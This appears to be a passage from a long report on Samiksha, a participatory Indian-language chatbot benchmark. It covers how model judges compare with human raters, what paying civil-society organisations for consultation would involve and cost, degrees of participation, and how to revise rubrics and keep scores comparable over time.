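On task quality, judges agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another. On the other two measures, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that people would agree with them. Averaging the five judges' scores helped, but on these two measures the average still matched people's ratings less closely than a single human rater did.

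The difference was largest in Bengali and almost disappeared in Telugu, although the samples for each language were small.

Mukherjee and colleagues give examples from the pilot of what the judges and people favoured. One Kannada speaker says the local health centre demands money for everything and asks how to complain. The judges favoured a detailed account of the complaints procedure. The answer closer to people's concerns addressed the user's dependence on the centre and possible fear of retaliation, and suggested going through a community health worker or complaining as a group. In another query, from the woman hoping for a normal delivery after a caesarean, the judges favoured a full list of complications, while people wanted the answer to begin with encouragement.

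The CSOs raised concerns like these in their interviews, but the pilot's rubric left them out or blurred them. Some raters apparently brought them back in. The researchers picked the examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happened.

Model judges do much better with simple labels. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a newer judge, Gemma 4, labelled whether chatbots had refused a request. For each of five Indian languages, a native speaker checked 320 of its labels, and agreement was almost perfect in four of the languages. The Telugu speaker rejected 68 labels, all for answers that Gemma had marked as refusals but the speaker thought had complied. A second judge, GPT-6 Luna, labelled some of the same answers and agreed closely with Gemma in Telugu too, so comparing the two judges would not have revealed the problem.

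Some of the CSOs' advice is almost this simple. A current judge could probably tell whether an answer gives a dose or recommends yoga for an urgent problem, provided a native speaker checked a sample in each language. Judging whether an answer reassures someone without misleading them is much more like the measures on which judges and people disagree.

Researchers often leave out the check by native speakers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in several languages or in languages with little training data. Eight never compared the judge's ratings with human or reference ratings, and three of them were judging under-represented languages such as Nepali and Yorùbá. Another paper built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where it was least likely to fail. The review recommends checking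 the judge in every language and documenting who the human raters were.

### What data workers cannot check

The pilot's data workers were confident in judging clarity, relevance and conciseness. They can also tell whether advice would work where they live, and may know more about local conditions than a doctor from another state.

Accuracy and safety differ from the other criteria because a wrong answer can still be clear, relevant and concise. For example, a chatbot might tell the Kannada speaker with diabetes who doesn't feel like taking tablets that a strict diet will let them stop. This is what the user hoped to hear, and the answer might suggest local foods such as ragi, a millet common in Karnataka. A rater without medical training could reasonably give it full marks for content, language, local knowledge and trust.

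Trust ratings can also differ sharply between people. A Malayalam speaker asked a model where to apply for a safe home loan. One rater scored the answer high for trust and local relevance, and another scored it low for both. Of the four subjects, raters disagreed most about finance. A banker or debt adviser could say whether the recommended lenders were sound, but the raters' trust in the answer can't establish that.

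The pilot team wanted a separate rubric for experts. Experts can't read every answer, but they can find fairly common faults by reading a sample. If 2 percent of a model's health answers are dangerous, a clinician who reads 150 randomly chosen answers has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous answer. At five minutes per answer, that takes twelve and a half hours per model. Finding rarer dangerous answers requires a larger sample or a targeted search. For example, a model judge could pick out every answer that mentions a dose for the clinician to read.

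The team should publish the number of dangerous answers separately, because readers would be unlikely to notice their effect on a model's mean score. If the clinician finds three dangerous answers among 150 and gives each the lowest possible score, 1 instead of 3, the mean falls by only 0.04.

### What a published score can claim

Samiksha's standalone ratings support a claim such as "Data workers found slightly fewer problems in Qwen3-235B-Instruct's answers than in GPT-5's, and trusted them slightly more." They don't show that Qwen3-235B-Instruct gives safer medical advice, because nobody with medical training rated enough answers. They are also of little use for choosing a chatbot today, since the models compared date from 2025 or earlier.

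A model judge's score shows only that this judge preferred these answers under these instructions. Before describing the score as an estimate of what people think, the team should report how well the judge agrees with people, in each language and on each measure, alongside how well people agree with one another. A correlation of 0.24 between the judge and people is less alarming if two people reach only 0.36 with each other than if they reach 0.8.

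Neither kind of score shows that a model behaves as the CSOs wanted. To test that, the team would have to ask CSO staff to rate a set of answers without seeing anyone else's ratings, then check whether data workers and judges rated the same answers highest and lowest. Bhat and colleagues came close by having experts rate several answers in their workshops, but they don't report how those ratings compared with the data workers'. Fifty answers would be enough to reveal a large mismatch. Until a team has done this, it can accurately say that CSOs advised on the rubric, but not that a high score means the CSOs would approve of the answers.

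## Pay, control and keeping organisations involved

A team has to go back to CSOs, perhaps a year after the first interview, to find out whether they approve of the answers that score well. Samiksha's pilot team planned to do this regularly and to start paying for it. By 2026 some organisations had returned, but those that gave interviews were still unpaid.

### What a single interview misses

Some advice goes out of date quickly. Suppose a maternity charity tells researchers in June how much a government scheme pays towards a hospital birth, and the amount changes in January. A rubric with the old figure will then penalise a correct answer, and data workers may not know why. Advice on how to talk about a family's objections should last longer.

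What organisations ask for may also change as models do. A charity that has seen chatbots answer one question at a time might ask for plain words and fewer diagnoses. If a later chatbot remembers what a woman told it last month, the charity may want a rule about what the chatbot repeats when her husband uses the phone, which nobody would have thought of in an interview about single answers.

Organisations need to see a rubric to correct mistakes in it. The pilot's CSOs wanted chatbots to begin by asking for missing details, but the rubric had no criterion for this. Hamna and colleagues mention follow-up contact with the five organisations, but don't say that the CSOs approved the four criteria.

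### Samiksha's plan and what happened in 2026

The pilot team wanted to build a "community of practice", a lasting group of organisations that it would consult throughout the work. CSOs would comment on topic lists, example queries, users' queries and rubrics. The team would add surveys and round-table discussions to its interviews. CSOs would also recommend experts to evaluate answers. The team would pay some of these experts for data work and work out how to pay the CSOs themselves.

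An organisation that had the time and shared the project's aims might become an anchor organisation. It would introduce the team to other CSOs in its network, review the design and execution closely, and check that the project still met the community's needs.

The report by Bhat and colleagues on the expansion shows how far the team got.

| Plan from the pilot | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| CSOs review topics, queries and rubrics | CSOs suggested topics in interviews; language experts checked the queries |
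| Round tables | Online workshops on health, education and finance |
| CSOs recommend experts | Eleven experts from six CSOs took part; no account of how the team found them |
| Payment for CSOs | None for the 14 interviewed; no information about the workshops |
| Anchor organisations | No mention |

The workshops were the main advance. Some participants came from CSOs that had already given interviews, so those organisations could now react to real answers. No workshop covered law, although the team had interviewed four legal CSOs.

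The team had little time to do more, because it published the pilot in September 2025 and its partners planned to launch the expanded benchmark at the India AI Impact Summit the following February. For later rounds, Bhat and colleagues plan more languages and subjects, discussions across subjects, and in-person workshops with both experts and community members. These changes would strengthen the consultation, but the plans do not include a payment scheme.

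The method has also begun to spread. In January 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project reported interest from Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka. A small version already run in Sri Lanka had found major gaps in how models performed there. The Project gave no figures and did not say whether this was the same work as its test of chatbots before the country's 2025 local elections. It also planned to launch benchmarks at the summit with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but did not explain who had written the questions or what Anthropic would do with the results.

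### Four degrees of participation

Words such as "co-designed" can describe anything from one phone call with an organisation to giving it full control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four degrees of participation, drawing on nine traditions of research and practice, including participatory democracy and user-centred design. The benchmark examples below are invented.

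| Degree | What participants do | Example for a maternity benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Express preferences | A charity ranks the team's five draft criteria |
| Include | Discuss options that others have prepared | Charities and mothers debate the draft and recommend changes |
| Collaborate | Help create the options | They write criteria with the researchers, who make the final choice |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | They decide what the benchmark is for, how to build it and whether to publish it |

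The researchers also ask four questions about a project: why it needs participation, what participants can influence, who takes part, and what form participation takes. A project can score differently on each. For example, mothers might write every criterion but have no say in which mothers the team invites.

Delgado and colleagues then examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Most of the projects only consulted people:

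- Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80.
- Participants helped shape the system's purpose in eight.
- Eighteen projects involved the same people more than once, and three kept community members involved throughout.
- None let participants decide against using AI.

The last figure is partly due to selection, since the researchers looked only at AI projects. The others are harder to explain this way. Interviewees blamed deadlines, managers' targets and short grants. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours," and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues argue that this isn't always true. A token consultation can use up people's time and make it harder for them to demand a real say later.

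A newer collection, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks quite different. It catalogues 131 participatory AI projects around the world and classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance, in which people help to oversee a system. Only six were public consultations.

These figures don't show that practice has improved since 2023. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a way for participants to influence decisions, a rule that would have excluded many of the projects in the earlier study. He warns that his counts describe the projects he collected, not the whole field. The searches were mainly in English and German, and only 11 projects were in Asia.

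Although the two studies chose projects very differently, both found that people rarely have a say in building the model itself. Eight of the 80 earlier projects let them influence things like the type of model or what it was trained to optimise. In Mushkani's collection, nine projects involved them in model development and 16 in training, compared with 57 in evaluation. Benchmarks may therefore be one of the easier places for outsiders to gain influence.

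Mushkani's collection has little data on how long that influence lasts, because only 29 records include the year a project ended and 79 projects are still marked as active.

### Samiksha's place on the scale

Samiksha's pilot mostly consulted CSOs. The researchers chose the organisations, asked for their views and then decided alone what to put in the rubric. The interviews were more open than a ranking exercise, since CSOs could raise subjects the team hadn't expected. The team also changed its method when it learned how little time CSOs had, giving up on collecting finished pairs, but it didn't let CSOs choose the method.

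The 2026 workshops came closer to inclusion because experts discussed answers and criteria with one another, but the researchers had selected the answers and written the criteria used for the ratings. Bhat and colleagues describe the sessions as "co-creation" of criteria. The sessions would count as collaboration if the researchers had included the experts' proposals in a revised rubric, but they have not presented one.

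Data workers had a larger part in making the benchmark because they wrote the queries, but they followed instructions, and language experts could reject their queries. The data workers had no reported say in the choice of models, the scoring formula or how the team published the results.

Samiksha still did better than most projects Delgado and colleagues studied, because it invited some organisations back. To reach collaboration, it would need to let CSOs help write the next rubric and see the final version before scoring starts. Ownership would take much more of their time, which many service organisations might reasonably prefer to spend on their clients.

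### Unpaid expertise

The sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Samiksha paid for the work but not for the consultation. In the pilot, data workers received 10 rupees (about 12 US cents) for each query they wrote or translated and 20 rupees for each response they evaluated, while the CSO representatives received nothing.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives reasons to see this as more than an oversight. It uses the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of exploitation, in which social arrangements regularly transfer the benefits of one group's effort to another. A CSO gives a benchmark team knowledge it has gathered over years. The team gets a publication, and an AI company may get a better product.

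The CSOs took part willingly, and better chatbots could help their clients. Most of the CSOs in the pilot also ran chatbots, so they had a direct interest in knowing which models worked. But a small charity still needs money to pay employees for their time, and it doesn't get that money from the chance that somebody else's software might improve.

Paying for the interviews would probably have added little to the cost. The expansion included about 150,000 human assessments, which would have cost 3 million rupees (about $35,000) at the pilot's rate of 20 rupees each. Fourteen hour-long interviews at 2,000 rupees an hour, a hypothetical but plausible fee, would have added 28,000 rupees, or less than 1 percent.

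Payment by the task rewards speed over thought. Someone who takes ten minutes to think of a question that worries them earns 60 rupees an hour from writing queries, while someone who writes a generic question every two minutes earns 300. Karya says it pays well above the Indian minimum wage, but an hourly rate would suit this kind of writing better.

Paying a CSO might make it less willing to criticise the project. A fixed fee for its time, due whether or not the team uses its advice, would reduce that risk. The fee should normally go to the organisation if an employee speaks during working hours, and to the individual if an expert or patient gives up their own time.

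### Participation as endorsement

A team can also cite people's participation as proof that its benchmark is fair. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, whom Delgado and colleagues quote, note that someone can be included in a group without ever participating in what it does. Branford and Kraft cite Birhane's and Sloane's work when they warn that participatory research may be used to legitimise established benchmarks.

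Samiksha has already come close to this. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote in January 2026 that experts and CSOs had reviewed a representative sample of the data workers' evaluations, and that the review "confirmed" that their judgements aligned with the workers'. Bhat and colleagues report no such comparison. The Project may have been referring to other results, but without figures, readers can't tell how closely the judgements matched.

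The CSOs should see any claim about their role before the team publishes it. A CSO might agree to "advised on health topics" but not to "validated the scores". Each should also be able to add a short comment, even a critical one, to the published results.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which supports civil-society organisations, has tried to make such involvement more than symbolic. ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* describes a framework that it developed with SocietyInside and more than 300 individuals and groups between 2022 and 2025. The framework has three conditions:

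- The purpose goes beyond the developer's own interests and reflects the needs of the people affected.
- The process is fair and brings in a wide range of people early enough to influence decisions.
- Participants can see what difference they made.

ECNL tested the framework in two pilots. It worked with the social media platform Discord on algorithmic tools for online safety, particularly for teenagers. It also helped the City of Amsterdam involve residents in designing "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces. ECNL says residents' advice led to changes in the Amsterdam system and increased trust that the city would act on feedback.

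These examples are encouraging, but ECNL was assessing its own framework and neither pilot concerned a benchmark. The third condition is the easiest to apply to benchmarks, because the team can send each CSO the table linking its remarks to the criteria.

### Whether anyone wants a chatbot

A benchmark compares chatbots with one another, so even the best score can't show that using a chatbot was a good idea. In *Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn’t responsible* (2025), the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign at Brown University criticises researchers for assuming that language models are the best tools for serving communities, and wants evaluations to consider "whether they should be used at all". Similarly, Branford and Kraft argue that a field may include a community's data in its tests while ignoring the community's view of what counts as a legitimate use.

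Samiksha's choice of partners makes this assumption hard to test. Most of the CSOs had built a chatbot or were planning one, so organisations that had considered chatbots and rejected them were probably underrepresented. One pilot CSO had already seen health workers choose not to use its chatbot, but the benchmark could not record that preference.

People already ask general chatbots about their health, whether or not charities approve, which is a good reason to test the answers. The Brown centre agrees that evaluation is worthwhile and recommends working with CSOs and local experts because they can find out where language models help and where they don't.

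ECNL's pilots brought people in early, but both partners were working on algorithmic tools. The pilots as described therefore do not show what happens when residents want no such tool.

A benchmark team could allow for that answer in three ways. It could ask CSOs which questions a chatbot should always pass to a person, and score the chatbot on whether it does so. It could include replies from a helpline worker or a good leaflet among the answers, without telling raters which is which. CSOs could also set a minimum standard before anyone sees the results, so the team can report "no model is good enough for this" instead of naming a winner.

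### Regional ownership and the laboratories

In *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) propose LatamBoard, an open website where Latin American institutions would publish their own benchmarks and compare AI systems. Anyone could run the benchmarks, and a government could use them to check a foreign model before buying it. The researchers point out that people who know what a correct answer looks like in medicine or law usually can't also write scoring software, design a representative sample and keep the benchmark running. They want tools that would let these experts write benchmarks directly.

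Daniel and colleagues propose that universities, public institutions, professional communities and companies contribute to LatamBoard in return for recognition. They do not list CSOs as a separate group. Recognition may be enough for a university that wants to be known for AI research, but a women's shelter needs money for its staff and may not want publicity. They also leave open who will maintain the benchmarks and pay for the computing. Until that is settled, local institutions may be unable to afford to run the tests, even if the region owns them.

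An open benchmark also lets AI companies use the questions to improve their systems. Daniel and colleagues welcome this, and describe programs that keep adjusting a system's instructions until its score rises. This can help users if the benchmark measures the right things. But under Samiksha's current rubric, a reply that only asks a follow-up question loses points. Training a model to score well could therefore teach it not to do what the CSOs had asked for first.

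Bhat and colleagues think a model judge that closely matches human preferences could help developers train models, but they warn against using one that has not been carefully calibrated. CSOs should have the chance to correct a rubric before a laboratory trains on it. The team should also keep some queries private and ask CSO staff to rate the answers to them, to check whether the higher scores reflect better advice.

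To keep queries private, Samiksha's team preferred models with public weights, which it could run without showing the queries to the developer. The exception was GPT-5, which the team used through Microsoft's Azure service. Any agreement that forbids a company from training on test questions should be in writing. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and, according to Branford and Kraft, promised only verbally not to train on it. OpenAI and Epoch AI, the organisation that built the benchmark, kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model.

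### A paid yearly cycle

The following schedule is a proposal for a health benchmark. It combines Samiksha's plan with the practices described above.

| Months | Work | Who is paid | What returns to the CSOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | CSOs review last year's topics and criteria | CSOs, 3 hours each | A list of their earlier requests and what became of each |
| 3–4 | Users write new queries; CSOs recommend experts and suggest panel members | Data workers and panel members, by the hour | Draft queries to comment on |
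| 5 | Round table on real answers and a draft rubric | CSOs and independent experts, 3 hours each | The revised rubric, with reasons for any rejected proposal |
| 6–8 | Data workers score answers; clinicians check a sample for danger | Data workers and clinicians | Early warning of any dangerous pattern |
| 9 | CSO staff rate 50 answers without seeing the scores | CSOs, 4 hours each | A comparison of their ratings with the data workers' |
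| 10 | The team presents the results before publication | CSOs, 1 hour each | Results by language, the worst answers and a test of the CSO's own chatbot |
| 11–12 | The team publishes the results and handles disputes | A part-time coordinator | A public reply to each objection |

This would take each CSO 11 hours. For 14 organisations at 2,000 rupees an hour, the fees would come to 308,000 rupees, about a tenth of the estimated cost of the expansion's human assessments. Eleven hours is more than the pilot's CSOs said they could manage, but they were unpaid. An organisation with less time could do only the first review and the results meeting, which together take four hours.

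A test of their own chatbot may be the most useful thing many CSOs get in return for taking part. A charity could see whether its chatbot tells people to go to hospital quickly enough, and whether a cheaper model would do as well.

### Changing or withdrawing a criterion

Different people should have the right to change different criteria. Anyone should be able to report a wrong price or telephone number, which the coordinator can check and correct at once. Clinicians should decide on criteria about medical safety and publish their evidence. A panel of users should review criteria that depend on what users prefer.

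A CSO should control criteria that express its own campaign position. If a tenants' union no longer wants chatbots to recommend a certain kind of settlement, the team should remove the union's name from that criterion immediately. The team can keep the criterion only if another organisation agrees to support it or the researchers take responsibility for it.

Mushkani's online collection has a useful procedure for this kind of disagreement. Anyone can dispute a record or attach a critical comment, and the comment stays separate from the record so that a later edit doesn't erase it. People can also ask the curators to hide sensitive information. Changes appear in periodic releases, and old releases remain available with a change log.

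A benchmark could work in much the same way. When an organisation withdraws a criterion, the team should keep the old rubric in the archive with a note, because readers need it to understand earlier scores. The team should make an exception if the text could identify or endanger someone. If a criterion rewards dangerous advice, such as a treatment that doctors now know to be harmful, the team should suspend it the same day instead of waiting for the yearly release, and mark the affected scores.

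### Keeping old and new scores comparable

A team that changes its rubric has to rescore the old answers, and this can change which model comes first. Suppose the new version starts to reward follow-up questions:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, 2026 answers | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| Model B, 2026 answers | 2.55 | 2.45 |
| Model C, 2027 answers | Not scored | 2.50 |

Model C is the best of the three models when all are scored with the same rubric, even though its 2.50 is lower than the 2.60 that the team published for model A. The team can't correct the old scores by subtracting the same amount from each. Models A and B scored an average of 0.15 points lower under the new rubric, but subtracting 0.15 from both would leave A ahead. The new rubric puts B ahead because B asks more questions.

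The comparison works only if all the models answered the same queries, so the team should keep some queries from year to year and store every answer in case a company withdraws the model. This year's raters should score the old and new answers in a random order, without knowing which is which. Otherwise a stricter group of raters could make newer models seem worse than older ones.

The sample has to be fairly large because the differences between models are small. If scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 300 answers has a margin of error of about 0.06 points, about as large as the standard deviation between models in Samiksha's human ratings. With 1,000 answers, the margin falls to about 0.03. At the pilot's rate, rescoring 1,000 answers would cost 20,000 rupees (about $230) per old model. A team with little money could rescore only the models that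 people still use.

### Depending on an anchor organisation or a laboratory

An anchor organisation can save a team months of work because other CSOs already trust it. But it is likely to introduce organisations that share its views. A small charity that depends on the anchor for referrals may also avoid contradicting it at a round table, so the charity's agreement there would be weak evidence of what it thinks.

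The anchor could also separate the researchers from the other CSOs. Delgado and colleagues found this kind of separation in projects where user research specialists dealt with the participants. A member of one AI team said, "I hardly got to talk to them at all." If the anchor sends the researchers a summary of what other CSOs think, the researchers are again relying on a stand-in instead of hearing from those CSOs directly.

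The team should therefore speak to every CSO directly and recruit some from outside the anchor's network. It should pay the anchor separately for coordination and let another organisation take over the role after two or three years. The anchor should have no veto over other organisations' criteria.

Money from a laboratory creates a different dependence. The laboratory may want easier topics or want to delay an embarrassing result, and the team may hold back without anyone asking it to. A written agreement can give the team the final decision on criteria and publication, withhold the private queries from the laboratory's developers, and require the team to name its funders from the start. Several funders would be safer than one, especially if the benchmark tests a funder's own model.

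Even a responsible funder can withdraw. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees had started a multi-year project hoping to find outside money later. A benchmark team can protect CSOs from the worst effects of lost funding by raising the money for a full cycle before the first interview. If it can't promise a second year, it should tell the organisations at the start and set aside the fees for the results meeting before it spends anything on scoring.
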